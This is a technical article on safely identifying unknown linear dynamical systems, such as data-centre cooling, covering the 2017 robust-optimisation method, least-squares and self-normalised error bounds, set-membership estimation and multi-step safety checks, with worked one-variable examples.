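# Safe exploration of unknown linear dynamical systems with robust optimisation and PAC-style error bounds

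## Learning a system while keeping it within limits

Safe exploration means learning how an unknown system responds to actions without pushing it past a safety limit. It is needed when a controller has to learn on real equipment, such as a robot, a vehicle or a cooling plant, because no simulator is accurate enough. Control engineers have long estimated models from recorded inputs and outputs, which they call system identification. Safe exploration adds the condition that the experiment must not cause damage.

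In a data centre, fans push air across the server floor and chilled water cools that air. Running the fans and water valves economically requires knowing how much each one changes the temperature of the air reaching the servers, and the direct way to find out is to vary them. But slowing a fan or partly closing a valve makes the air warmer, and above some threshold the servers slow down or suffer damage.

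Old operating records are a poor substitute for experimenting on the system. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) used a learning controller to cool a real server floor after a few hours of exploration. They had historical data, but the existing controllers had kept the floor in such a narrow range of conditions that a model fitted to the data might simply predict no change. So they varied the fan speeds and valve settings at random for three hours, within a range that the historical data suggested was safe. For a floor without such records, they recommend starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually, but they give no rule for how far to widen it.

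Three of the same Google researchers had worked on such a rule the year before. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) starts from one action the operators know is safe and grows a ball of permitted actions around it as the model improves.

### The system and the task

The 2017 method applies to a linear-Gaussian system:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

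The state x(t) is a list of d numbers, for instance temperatures at several points. The action u(t) is a list of d′ numbers, the settings the controller chooses. The matrix A describes how the current state affects the next one, and B describes how the actions affect it. The noise is a fresh draw at every step from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The learner observes states and actions but does not know A and B. The simulated cooling unit that Lu and colleagues used had five state variables and two actions (fan speed and water flow), so A and B together contained 35 unknown numbers.

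The learner acts in trajectories of T steps, where T is the horizon. Every trajectory must stay within the constraints, and the learner must end with estimates of A and B that lie within a distance ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − α. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries. A guarantee of this form is called a PAC-style bound (for "probably approximately correct"), and ε is the error radius. Without the constraints, the learner could apply random actions as large as the hardware allows until it had enough data.

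Some purposes do not require accurate parameter estimates. In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023) instead count learning as successful when every model that still fits the data predicts the next state to within a set tolerance, at all states from which the true system stays safe. Lu and colleagues concede that a good controller does not necessarily require a fully accurate model.

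The 2017 method also assumes that the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The system is then Schur stable, and the influence of past states dies out. If the spectral radius is above 1, the state grows without bound from some starting points. In practice, the method requires equipment that settles by itself when the controls are held constant, such as a server room under constant cooling, but generally not a drone with its motors at fixed speeds.

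The remaining assumptions are harder to satisfy. The learner must observe the complete state, but real sensors measure it imperfectly, so on the real server floor Lazic and colleagues gave their model the last five readings of each variable. The dynamics there were also not linear, although a linear approximation was good enough over the range that mattered for control. The assumption of independent noise leaves out slow outside influences such as server load or the temperature of the incoming water, so they had to model these as separate measured quantities.

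### What counts as safe

Each constraint has the form x ≤ s, where x is one state variable and s is its threshold. A variable without a limit gets a threshold so high that it has no effect. An interval can be written in the same form by adding the variable −x to the state and setting an upper limit on it too. For example, a minimum of 18 degrees becomes −x ≤ −18.

When a system is noisy, safety can be defined in two ways. A sequence of actions is safe in expectation if the average state satisfies the constraints at every step from 1 to T. It is safe with high probability if the whole trajectory satisfies them with probability at least 1 − γ. For example, a sequence that holds the average temperature exactly at the threshold is safe in expectation, but at each such step the actual temperature has an even chance of exceeding the threshold. Lu and colleagues suggest that safety in expectation,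 the weaker condition, may be enough when transitions are nearly deterministic, and note that safety with high probability may be harder to verify computationally. Their experiments test only safety in expectation.

The high-probability guarantee holds if the chance of a violation at each step is below γ/T, since the chances over T steps then add up to less than γ. With γ = 0.05 and T = 20, the limit is 0.0025 per step. This is stricter than necessary because air that is too warm at one step is likely to be too warm at the next, and the sum counts the two violations separately. The guarantee covers only one trajectory. If each of a hundred trajectories has the full 5% chance of a violation, about five can be expected to have one.

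γ limits the effect of noise in a single run, while α is the chance that the true parameters lie outside the error radius. If they do, every safety check based on the estimate may be wrong at once, and repeating the run does not average out the mistake.

The operators must supply only one thing, a nominal safe action written u*. Lu and colleagues assume a set of starting states from which applying u* at every step keeps the whole trajectory within the limits with probability at least 1 − γ. Such an action is easy to identify in a data centre, where setting the fans and water flow very high is expensive but keeps the air cold. They also expect u* to bring the system back from ordinary excursions, so one can apply it between trajectories until the system settles, then begin again from the same state.

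The learner tries to find a safe action region, a set of actions from which any sequence of T actions is safe. This condition is strict because, in a system that tends to oscillate, a series of pushes timed to the oscillation can drive the state further than any constant action from the same set. Checking only constant actions could therefore miss unsafe sequences. Once it has a safe action region, the learner can draw actions from it at random without checking each new sequence. A safe ball of radius δ is a safe action region made of all actions within distance δ of a known safe action.

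### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Certifying any action other than u* requires a model that predicts where the action leads, and learning that model requires data from actions other than u*. If the action is always u*, the term B u* is constant, and no amount of data can separate the effect of the fans from the effect of the water. Identification requires persistent excitation, meaning enough variation in the actions for the data to determine all the parameters. But the learner may use only actions that are safe under every plausible model, a difficulty that *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) describes.

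The same dependence can also help the learner, because a more accurate model makes it possible to certify a larger safe zone, and data from a larger zone make the model more accurate. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies the equilibrium at which this process stops, where neither the zone nor the model can be improved further.

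Ahmadi and colleagues argue that safe learning would be impossible with no knowledge of the dynamics, because for any starting point one can imagine dynamics that quickly take the system out of the safe region. Yang and colleagues add that the safe zone can expand only if data from inside it carry information about what lies outside, which in their general setting requires the dynamics to be continuous in a suitable sense. Linearity meets this requirement extremely well. The same A and B govern small and large actions, so small movements around u* are in principle enough to predict the effect of large ones. Linearity is therefore strong prior knowledge, but it is easy to overlook because it is part of the problem statement.

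The methods all assume linearity but differ in what else operators must provide. A single safe action is probably the easiest thing to provide, at least for a plant that has been running for years, since nobody has to specify a value for any entry of A or B. This more or less requires the system to be Schur stable, because a fixed action cannot hold an unstable system in place against noise. The 2017 procedure needs slightly more than a single safe action u*, since it also takes as input a small initial radius around u* within which all actions are already safe.

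A safe controller can do more than a safe action because it reacts to the state, so it can stabilise a system that would drift away under any constant setting. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) assumes a linear controller that keeps the linearised process exponentially stable. Finding such a controller can be difficult. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) criticises methods that rely on safe backup policies because it is not clear how to find those policies. Stability also does not guarantee safety. In *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, Liu and Khosravi (2026) discuss a method that adds a small probing signal to a stabilising controller, and they note that it limits only the deviation caused by the probing. The output may still cross a limit for other reasons.

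Some methods require a set of safe states. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) assumes that the system starts inside a known safe set. This assumption is comparable to the "safe seed" of earlier exploration methods and to the terminal sets of model-predictive control, which plans a short way ahead at every step and needs each plan to end somewhere safe. Liu and Khosravi object that a safe terminal region and a policy that keeps the system inside it may be difficult to obtain in practice.

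Ahmadi and colleagues instead start with a set of models and assume that it contains the true one. They count a state as a safe starting point only if the trajectory from it stays within the limits under every model in the set. Each observed trajectory eliminates the models inconsistent with it, so the set of safe starting points can only grow. This method computes the safe starting points instead of assuming them, but somebody has to bound the entries of A before seeing any data, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true A lies outside those bounds.

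A prior distribution over the parameters is a less strict version of the same idea. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) assumes that the true parameters are drawn from a known prior. Liu and Khosravi start with a deliberately wide Gaussian prior over the responses of a stable linear system, proceed cautiously, and reduce the uncertainty as they collect data.

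Some methods need less prior knowledge of the system, but they lose the guarantee. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller et al., 2026) lists the knowledge each family of methods requires and the guarantees it can give. Model-free reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error without modelling the system, needs little more than a reward function and a definition of the states and actions, but it has no intrinsic guarantees about how the controlled system will behave.

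### Where the 2017 method came from

The closest predecessor is *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014), which assumes that part of the dynamics is known and the rest is an unknown disturbance that depends on the state. The method first bounds the disturbance conservatively, then computes the set of states from which some control strategy can keep the system within its limits for any disturbance inside that bound. The learner can apply any control in the interior of this set until the system reaches the boundary, where a safe control takes over. As data accumulate, the bound is tightened using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point.

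Lu and colleagues fix the starting state and look for safe actions, whereas Akametalu and colleagues look for safe states to explore from. Lu and colleagues' method does not need a partly known model, and it avoids computing the safe set of states, a computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. But it gives up the takeover at the boundary, so its certified actions must be safe in any order, without anyone monitoring the state and intervening.

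Lu and colleagues take the idea of a worst case over a set of models from research on robust Markov decision processes. The goal in that research is to find a policy that performs best when an adversary picks the true model from the set. Their 2017 method uses the same kind of adversary, but only to check whether the actions stay safe. Bounded-noise identification, an older branch of control theory, also works with sets of models, but it assumes only that the noise never exceeds some bound. Lu and colleagues instead assume Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so their guarantees on trajectories can only be probabilistic.

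### A one-variable example

A system with a single state variable and a single action is enough to follow the calculations by hand:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.2 u(t) + noise

The noise has standard deviation 0.05, the system starts at x(0) = 0, and the constraint is x ≤ 1. For example, x could be the temperature above its normal level and u a cut in cooling, both in convenient units. The spectral radius is 0.8. The learner knows the constraint and the nominal safe action u* = 0, but not the coefficients 0.8 and 0.2.

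Suppose the controller applies the same action u at every step. The average state settles at the value x̄ that satisfies x̄ = 0.8 x̄ + 0.2 u, which gives x̄ = u. Starting from x(0) = 0, the average moves towards u without overshooting, reaching 0.2u after one step and 0.36u after two. With the action u* = 0, the average stays at 0 whatever the two coefficients are, so an operator can know without a model that this action is safe, at least in expectation.

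### The method as a loop

Starting from u* and a small radius around it, the method of Lu and colleagues goes round the same four steps until the error radius is as small as the user wants:

1. Estimate: fit A and B by least squares to all the data so far.
2. Bound: compute the error radius ε within which the true parameters lie with probability at least 1 − α.
3. Test: for a candidate radius δ, search for a model within ε of the estimate and a sequence of actions within δ of the safe action that together break a constraint.
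4. Enlarge: adopt the largest δ for which the search finds no violation, run new trajectories with random actions from that ball, and return to the first step with the new data.

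## Estimating the model and bounding the error

The first two steps of the loop estimate A and B and compute the error radius ε. If ε is too large, almost no action passes the safety test, and if it is too small, the learner may permit an action that is unsafe on the real system.

### Least squares from a time series

Put the state and the action at step t into one list z(t) = (x(t), u(t)) of d + d′ numbers, and write θ = [A B] for the matrix with A and B side by side. The system becomes

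x(t+1) = θ z(t) + noise

This is a linear regression in which z(t) predicts x(t+1). Least squares picks the matrix θ̂ with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors over the n recorded transitions:

θ̂ = [Σ x(t+1) z(t)ᵀ] [Σ z(t) z(t)ᵀ]⁻¹

Substituting the system equation for x(t+1) gives the error:

θ̂ − θ = [Σ noise(t) z(t)ᵀ] [Σ z(t) z(t)ᵀ]⁻¹

The first bracket is the accidental correlation between the noise and the data. Its terms have random signs, so it grows only like √n. The second bracket grows like n before it is inverted, so the error shrinks like 1/√n. The regression also splits into d separate regressions, since row ℓ of θ predicts only state variable ℓ.

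The average of z(t) z(t)ᵀ over a long run is the data covariance Q (strictly a covariance only if the data have zero mean). Its smallest eigenvalue, λmin(Q), is the smallest mean squared size of the data along any direction.

### The 2017 bound, step by step

Lu and colleagues begin with a classical large-sample result, which does not need the transitions to be independent of each other. If the actions are persistently exciting, each row of θ̂ approaches a normal distribution centred on the true row, with covariance σ²Q⁻¹/n. Call the error in one row Δ. Then n ΔᵀQΔ/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with d + d′ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of d + d′ squared standard normal numbers. If F⁻¹ denotes its quantile function, then with probability 1 − α

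n ΔᵀQΔ / σ² < F⁻¹(1 − α)

The rows that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate, longer in directions where the data varied less. Lu and colleagues replace the ellipsoid with the smallest ball that contains it. Since ΔᵀQΔ is at least λmin(Q) times the squared length of Δ, the length of Δ is below σ√(F⁻¹(1 − α)/(n λmin(Q))).

That covers one row. To cover all d rows at once, they allow each row a failure probability of α/d, so the total is at most α, and add up the d squared errors. The result is the error radius:

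ε = σ √( d F⁻¹(1 − α/d) / (n λmin(Q)) )

More noise widens the radius, but less than in proportion to σ, because noise also moves the state and so raises λmin. The number of transitions n appears under the square root, so halving the radius takes four times the data. A wider range of actions also raises λmin, so fewer samples are needed for the same radius. The radius is less sensitive to the confidence level. With one state variable and one action, reducing α from 0.05 to 0.001 widens it by only about half.

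The dimension enters twice, through the factor d and through the degrees of freedom. For the simulated cooling unit, with five state variables and two actions, d F⁻¹(1 − α/d) at α = 0.05 is 5 × 18.5, or about 92. But the noise in the five variables is independent, so the errors in the five rows are independent in the limit, and the sum of their chi-squared variables is chi-squared with 35 degrees of freedom. Using the 95% quantile of that distribution, 49.8, in place of 92 would give the same radius with a little over half the data.

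Neither Q nor σ is known in practice. Lu and colleagues replace Q with the average of z(t) z(t)ᵀ over the recorded data. They estimate σ² by dividing the sum of squared prediction errors by d(n − d − d′), subtracting d + d′ because each row has that many fitted numbers. Alternatively, the operators can measure the noise by running the nominal safe action for a long time. The analysis treats σ as known, and Lu and colleagues suggest using a high-probability upper bound when it is not. *Joint Identification of Linear Dynamics and Noise Covariance via Distributional Estimation* (2026) fits the dynamics and the noise covariance together from a single trajectory of a stable system, and proves that the error falls at about the usual 1/√n rate.

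### Why the nominal action alone cannot identify B

If every action in the data equals u*, the data cannot separate the effects of the different actions, so λmin is zero and the formula gives an infinite radius. For any direction v in the space of actions that is perpendicular to u*, the vector w = (0, v), with zeros for the state variables, satisfies wᵀz(t) = v·u* = 0 at every step. Then wᵀQw = 0, so Q has an eigenvalue of zero.

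This argument needs at least two actions, or u* = 0 as in the one-variable example. If there is a single action, held at a non-zero value, B can be identified, but only if the model has no constant term. Models of real equipment usually need a constant term, which Lu and colleagues represent as an extra action fixed at 1. The effect of a constant action then can't be distinguished from the constant term, so λmin is zero again.

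Data from u* can still identify A, because the noise moves the state, and they can identify σ.

### The radius in the one-variable example

In the one-variable example, with coefficients 0.8 and 0.2 and σ = 0.05, suppose the learner draws each action uniformly between −0.45 and 0.45. The variance of the action is 0.45²/3 = 0.0675. In the long run the variance v of the state satisfies

v = 0.64 v + 0.04 × 0.0675 + 0.0025

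which gives v = 0.0144. The current action is independent of the current state, so Q is diagonal with entries 0.0144 and 0.0675, and λmin = 0.0144. With d = 1 and two degrees of freedom, the 95% quantile is 5.99, and

ε = 0.05 √(5.99 / (0.0144 n)) ≈ 1.02/√n

After 400 transitions the radius is about 0.05.

The ellipse inside this ball extends 0.051 in the direction of the coefficient 0.8 but only 0.024 in the direction of 0.2, so the ball has about twice the ellipse's area. The difference depends partly on units, since measuring u on another scale changes its entry in Q. Doubling the noise raises the radius only to 1.30/√n, because the state then varies more. Restarting from x = 0 every 20 steps gives the state less time to spread, so λmin falls to 0.0124 and the radius rises slightly to 1.10/√n.

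### What the large-sample bound leaves out

The ellipsoid would be exact for any n if the learner had fixed all the z(t) in advance and the noise were Gaussian with known size. But the states in z(t) depend on earlier noise. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) notes that the classical ellipsoid is not valid when the regression inputs are not fixed or the noise terms are not independent and identically distributed.

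The normal limit holds for the systems that the 2017 method assumes, at least while the rule for choosing actions stays the same. For systems without actions, Zhou and Tu (2026) give the conditions in *CLT-Optimal Parameter Error Bounds for Linear System Identification*. One long trajectory is enough if the spectral radius is below 1. If the radius is 1 or more, the limit from one trajectory is generally not normal, but many independent trajectories of fixed length give a normal limit for any A. However, the limit doesn't establish how large n must be for the normal approximation to be accurate, and the learner has the least data when it makes its first enlargements.

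Using estimates of σ and λmin can also make the radius too small. In the one-variable example with ten transitions, allowing for the uncertainty in σ would widen even the classical fixed-input radius by 22%. With 400 transitions, the correction is negligible. The formula also makes no allowance for overestimating λmin, which shrinks the radius.

I would expect adaptivity to be the most serious gap, but since the loop is explicit one can at least trace its effect.

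The range of actions in each round depends on the estimate from the round before. If early noise makes the coefficient of u look too small, the safety test permits larger actions, which quickly correct the estimate. If early noise makes it look too large, the learner stays with small actions and the error persists. Estimates of the coefficient therefore tend to be too high on average, but the formula assumes errors centred on zero.

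### Bounds that allow adaptive data

A different kind of bound deals with both the finite sample and the adaptive choice of actions. In *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) prove it for regressions in which each new input may depend in any way on the past. They add a small constant r to the diagonal of the summed data matrix:

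V = r I + Σ z(t) z(t)ᵀ

The estimate θ̂ now uses V in place of the plain sum. For one row of θ, with probability at least 1 − α, the error Δ satisfies

√(ΔᵀVΔ) ≤ σ √( 2 log( √(det V / det(r I)) / α ) ) + S √r

at every time step simultaneously. S is an upper limit on the length of the true row. The noise need only be sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and σ is then the constant that limits the tails. The determinant of V measures how much information the data contain in all directions together.

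The proof fixes a direction and tracks the running sum of the noise multiplied by the data in that direction. Subtracting half the sum's accumulated variance and taking the exponential gives a process whose expected value never exceeds 1, for any rule that chooses the next input using only the past. Averaging over all directions with normal weights keeps the expected value at or below 1 and produces the determinant in the bound. A non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/α with probability at most α, which gives the bound at any single time. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues extend it to all times by applying the argument at the first time the inequality fails.

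The bound is called "self-normalised" because it divides the noise term by the square root of the data's own covariance. Applying it to each row with α/d covers the whole matrix. *Near optimal finite time identification of arbitrary linear dynamical systems* (Sarkar and Rakhlin, 2018) gives a version for all rows together.

The self-normalised bound has a larger radius and requires one more piece of prior knowledge, the limit S. In the one-variable example, suppose S = 1, r = 0.0025 and the data have their expected covariance. After 400 transitions, the self-normalised radius is about 0.12, compared with 0.05 from the large-sample formula. It takes roughly 2,500 transitions to shrink to 0.05. This is a large difference for a method meant to save samples, but the smaller radius has not been proved valid for data collected in this way.

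Recent work relaxes the assumption on the noise. *A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales* (2024) uses the variance of the noise as well as a bound on its tails, and *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) derives confidence ellipsoids for regression on data that arrive step by step. The gain is small for Gaussian noise, whose variance already determines its tails, but can be large for equipment that is usually quiet and occasionally jolted. Zhou and Tu give an example in which the noise is M or −M with total probability 1/M² and zero otherwise. Its variance is 1 for every M, but the constant that sub-Gaussian bounds use in place of the variance grows without limit as M increases.

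### Fixing the experiments in advance

The learner can also avoid the statistical difficulty by choosing the inputs beforehand. In *Learning Linearized Models from Nonlinear Systems under Initialization Constraints with Finite Data*, Xin, She and colleagues (2025) run many one-step experiments, each starting in a permitted region. Each experiment moves one state variable or action a distance q from a centre point. After cycling through all of them, they repeat the cycle with the opposite sign. Because each experiment lasts only one step, the error bound holds for any spectral radius.

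The bound also covers systems that are only approximately linear. As q grows, the error due to noise falls but the error due to curvature rises, so beyond some point larger movements make the linear model worse. With the best choice of q, the error falls at a rate of at least n^(−1/4), compared with the usual 1/√n for a truly linear system.

For the one-variable example with q = 0.45 and 400 experiments, the bound gives a radius of about 0.11. The classical ellipsoid, which is exact here because the inputs are fixed, gives 0.019, so the general bound is far from tight in this case. The practical difficulty is that the state must be set to a chosen value before every experiment. This is easy in a simulator, but operators on a server floor can mostly just wait for the temperatures to settle.

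### Keeping the guarantee through repeated updates

Each pass through the loop produces a new estimate and a new radius. If each radius fails with probability α, the chance that at least one fails can approach Kα after K passes. With α = 0.05 and ten passes, the guarantee that every radius holds could be as weak as 50%. Dividing α by the planned number of passes brings the bound on the total failure probability back to α. If the number of passes is unknown, the learner can assign each pass a smaller failure probability than the last, with all of them summing to α. Neither correction makes the large-sample formula valid for adaptive data.

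A bound that holds at all times simultaneously needs no such division. The learner can update any number of times and decide when to stop based on the results. It can also keep only the models that lie in every confidence set so far, so that the set of plausible models never grows. On the same event of probability 1 − α, the true model lies in all of these sets and is never discarded.

Updating at every step is still wasteful. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues recompute only when the determinant of V has doubled, so the number of updates is proportional to log n. In the one-variable example, the determinant grows roughly like n², so the learner would update each time the data had grown by about 40%. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026) use the same rule in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* for a controller that must satisfy constraints at every step. They also leave the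 most recent data out of each estimate, so that the current policy depends only on events some steps back. This lets them predict the spread of the state as if the policy had been fixed beforehand.

### How fast the error can fall

Another line of theory asks how much data any given system requires. In *Learning Without Mixing*, Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018) study least squares on one trajectory without actions, with Gaussian noise and a spectral radius of at most 1. They measure the error in the operator norm, the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector. For a stable system and a long enough trajectory, with probability at least 1 − α the error is at most a constant times

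√( d log(d/α) / (n λmin(Γ)) )

where Γ = I + AAᵀ + A²(A²)ᵀ + … describes how strongly past noise excites the state. The noise level cancels out, because noise is the only thing that moves the system.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that estimation error shrinks as the spectral radius approaches 1. A system that settles slowly accumulates more noise, so its state moves further and the data contain more information. For one variable with coefficient a and no actions, the standard error is about √((1 − a²)/n), which is 0.6/√n at a = 0.8 and 0.14/√n at a = 0.99. Earlier bounds became worse near 1 because their proofs treated observations as nearly independent only when they were far enough apart, and the effects of past states take longer to fade in a slowly settling system. For safe exploration, the drawback is that larger movements also bring the state closer to its limits.

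Sarkar and Rakhlin extend the analysis to unstable systems. The error falls like 1/√n for stable systems, like 1/n up to logarithmic factors when the eigenvalues have magnitude close to 1, and exponentially when all of them have magnitude greater than 1. But if an eigenvalue with magnitude greater than 1 has several independent eigenvectors, least squares may not converge to the true matrix, even when the signal is far stronger than the noise.

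The learner cannot use these results directly as ε because they contain unspecified constants and depend on Γ, and therefore on the unknown A. The tutorial *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) therefore calls such guarantees qualitative and turns to ellipsoids computed from the data. Lu and colleagues also need a number they can compute. The theory is more useful for planning, such as judging whether an experiment will take hours or months.

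Even for planning, the standard bounds can be pessimistic. Zhou and Tu show that these bounds can overstate the squared error by a factor of up to d, because they treat every direction as if it had the least information. In one of their examples, d independent state variables have long-run variances of 1, 4, 9 and so on up to d². The usual bound on the summed squared error is proportional to d²/n, while the true error is proportional to d/n. The ball in the 2017 method also treats every direction this way, because it uses λmin(Q) in place of Q.

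Zhou and Tu prove a bound on the average squared error that gets arbitrarily close to the correct value with enough data. The safety test, however, needs a radius that holds with high probability. The simplest conversion divides the bound on the average by α, which multiplies the radius by about 4.5 at α = 0.05 and can cancel the benefit of the sharper bound.

### Systems that are hard to learn

*Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) proves that, for certain classes of linear systems, the number of samples any algorithm needs to learn the system grows exponentially with the number of state variables. These classes include systems with fewer actions than state variables and weak links between the states.

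For example, suppose the variables form a chain in which the action moves only the first variable, and each variable moves the next a tenth as much as it moves itself. The fifth variable then moves a ten-thousandth as much as the first, and its variance is smaller by a factor of 10⁸. If nothing else moves the fifth variable, estimating its effect on a noisy sixth takes 10⁸ times as many samples as estimating an effect of the first variable with the same accuracy.

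The same work proves that least squares needs a number of samples at most exponential in the controllability index, which is roughly the number of steps the actions need to influence every state variable. This index is at least 3 for the simulated cooling unit. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) finds that learning to stabilise such systems, or to control them with low control cost, can also be exponentially hard, even when accurate parameter estimates are not required.

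The 2017 model excludes the worst of these cases by assuming independent noise of equal size in every state variable, which gives each variable a standard deviation of at least σ whatever the actions are. If the actions are independent of the state and vary at least as much as the noise, λmin(Q) is at least σ², and ε is at most √(d F⁻¹(1 − α/d)/n). On real equipment, disturbances often enter at only a few points, so an operator should check λmin in the data before relying on this bound.

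### Bounded noise and set membership

If the noise can never exceed a known limit, the learner can discard models with certainty. Set membership estimation keeps every θ for which the implied noise, x(t+1) − θ z(t), stays within the limit at every recorded step. The true model always remains in this set if the limit is correct. This guarantee involves no α and no large-sample approximation, and it holds even when the data are collected adaptively.

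The set can also shrink faster than a least-squares radius. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets for Control Dynamics via Set Membership* (2023) proves that its diameter falls like 1/n, up to logarithms, when the noise is independent over time and comes close to its limits often enough. For example, if a constant is estimated from n measurements with uniform noise between −1 and 1, the average has an error of about 1/√n. But the constant must be at least the largest measurement minus 1, and this lower bound is typically within about 2/n of the true value. The bound comes from an extreme measurement, so how fast the set shrinks depends on how often such measurements occur.

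The faster rate does not contradict the known lower bound of order 1/√n, because that bound is for Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. However, the guaranteed diameter grows quickly with dimension. It contains the factor d^1.5 (d + d′)², which is about 550 for the cooling unit before constants and logarithms. With moderate amounts of data, the faster rate may therefore not improve the proven guarantee.

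The bound on the noise must also be nearly exact. If it is too small, the method may discard the true model, and if it is too large, the set stops shrinking before it reaches a single point. *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees* (2024) assumes a tight bound and cites earlier work that learns the bound together with the model. *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends the convergence rates from box-shaped noise bounds to general convex ones.

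Set membership works poorly with Gaussian noise. In the one-variable example, we could assume a noise limit of four standard deviations, or 0.2. The chance that any of 400 noise terms exceeds this limit is about 2.5%, which is acceptable. But noise terms close to 0.2 are almost as rare, so few observations rule out any models and the set shrinks slowly. Set membership works better where physics or sensor design imposes a hard limit that the noise regularly approaches.

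## Which actions are safe under every plausible model

The estimates Â and B̂ and the error radius ε define a set of plausible models. The third step of the loop is to decide whether an action, or every action in a ball, keeps the state within its limits under every model in that set. For a single time step, a short formula gives the exact answer. Over a trajectory, the same error in A acts again at every time step, so an exact answer is available only in simple cases.

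### One step ahead

Write z = (x(0), u) for the current state and the action in one list, and θ_ℓ for row ℓ of [A B], which predicts state variable ℓ. The average next value of that variable is θ_ℓ · z. If the true row differs from the estimated row by Δ, the prediction is wrong by Δ · z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most ‖Δ‖ ‖z‖, with equality when Δ points in the same direction as z. The largest average value over all models within ε of the estimate is therefore

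θ̂_ℓ · z + ε‖z‖

An action is safe in expectation for one step under every plausible model exactly when this number is at most s_ℓ for each constrained variable ℓ. The margin ε‖z‖ grows with the size of the action, so an estimate may be accurate enough to certify small actions but not large ones.

Lu and colleagues derive the same two terms but misplace a bracket. They print ε(‖z‖ + θ̂_ℓ · z), which multiplies the prediction by ε. In the one-variable example, with x(0) = 0, u = 10 and ε = 0.05, the correct worst case is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, above the limit of 1. The printed formula gives 0.05 × (10 + 2) = 0.6, so the action would wrongly count as safe.

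The ellipsoid from which the ball came gives a tighter test. Maximising Δ · z over the ellipsoid n ΔᵀQΔ/σ² ≤ F⁻¹ gives the margin

σ √( F⁻¹ · zᵀQ⁻¹z / n )

which is never larger than the ball's margin, because zᵀQ⁻¹z is at most ‖z‖²/λmin(Q). After the 400 transitions of the earlier calculation, the margin for an action u from x(0) = 0 is 0.051|u| with the ball and 0.024|u| with the ellipse. When the state is zero, only the error in the coefficient of u matters, and the data determine that coefficient better than the other one.

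Treating the rows separately also reduces the margin. The ball allows the combined error of all d rows to fall on a single row, but the derivation of ε limits the error in each row to ε/√d. A one-step test with this smaller radius is just as valid, and it reduces the margin by a factor of 2.2 for the simulated cooling unit, which has five state variables.

### Why one safe step is not enough

An action can keep the next state safe and still make a later violation unavoidable. Lu and colleagues show this with a noise-free system whose model the learner knows exactly:

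A = [[1/2, 1], [0, 0]], B = [[0, 0], [1, 0]], x(0) = (1/2, 0), u(0) = (1, 0)

Only the first state variable has a limit, and the limit is 1. The first two steps are

x(1) = (1/2 · 1/2 + 0, 1) = (1/4, 1)

x(2) = (1/2 · 1/4 + 1, u₁) = (9/8, u₁)

where u₁ is the first component of the second action. The state is well inside the limit after one step and outside it after two, whatever the learner does in between. (Lu and colleagues print the last component as 1 + u₁, but the second row of A is zero. The slip does not affect the argument.)

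This happens because the action changes the second variable, which changes the first variable one step later. A water valve would behave like this if it changed the temperature of a cooling coil first and the temperature of the air afterwards. The one-step test of the first variable does not depend on the action, so from this starting state every action passes it. The two-step test requires the first component of u(0) to be at most 7/8.

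The spectral radius here is 1/2, so the system is stable and settles quickly. The whole trajectory still needs checking, even when the system is stable and the model is perfect.

### The state after many steps

Applying the system equation τ times gives

x(τ) = A^τ x(0) + Σ A^(τ−1−t) (B u(t) + noise(t)), with t running from 0 to τ − 1

The most recent action enters with A⁰ = I, and older actions enter with higher powers of A. Lu and colleagues print A^t where the formula should have A^(τ−1−t), which reverses the order of the actions. This makes no difference for a constant action or for a ball, since the ball also contains the reverse of every sequence in it. It matters when the learner checks one particular sequence, which Lu and colleagues suggest their procedure can also do. In the one-variable example, the actions 0 and then 6 lead to an average of 0.2 · 6 = 1.2 after two steps. The reversed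 formula gives 0.16 · 6 = 0.96, just under the limit.

The average state is the same expression without the noise. The variance of variable ℓ is

σ² Σ ‖row ℓ of A^k‖², with k running from 0 to τ − 1

It depends on neither the actions nor the starting state, so exploration moves the average but does not change the spread around it.

A spectral radius below 1 keeps this sum bounded as τ grows. By Gelfand's formula, ‖A^k‖^(1/k) approaches the spectral radius as k grows, so for any ρ between the spectral radius and 1, there is a constant C such that ‖A^k‖ ≤ Cρ^k for every k. The variance is then at most σ²C²/(1 − ρ²). *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) uses the smallest such C to measure the transient response, meaning how strongly the system can amplify a disturbance before the disturbance dies out.

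The matrix A in the delay example has a spectral radius of 1/2 but stretches some vectors by a factor of 1.12. With ρ = 1/2, its constant C is √5 and the bound on the variance is 6.7σ², while the exact long-run variance of the first variable is 2.7σ². In the one-variable example, C is 1 and the bound is exact. The variance approaches 0.0025/0.36 = 0.0069, so the standard deviation approaches 0.083.

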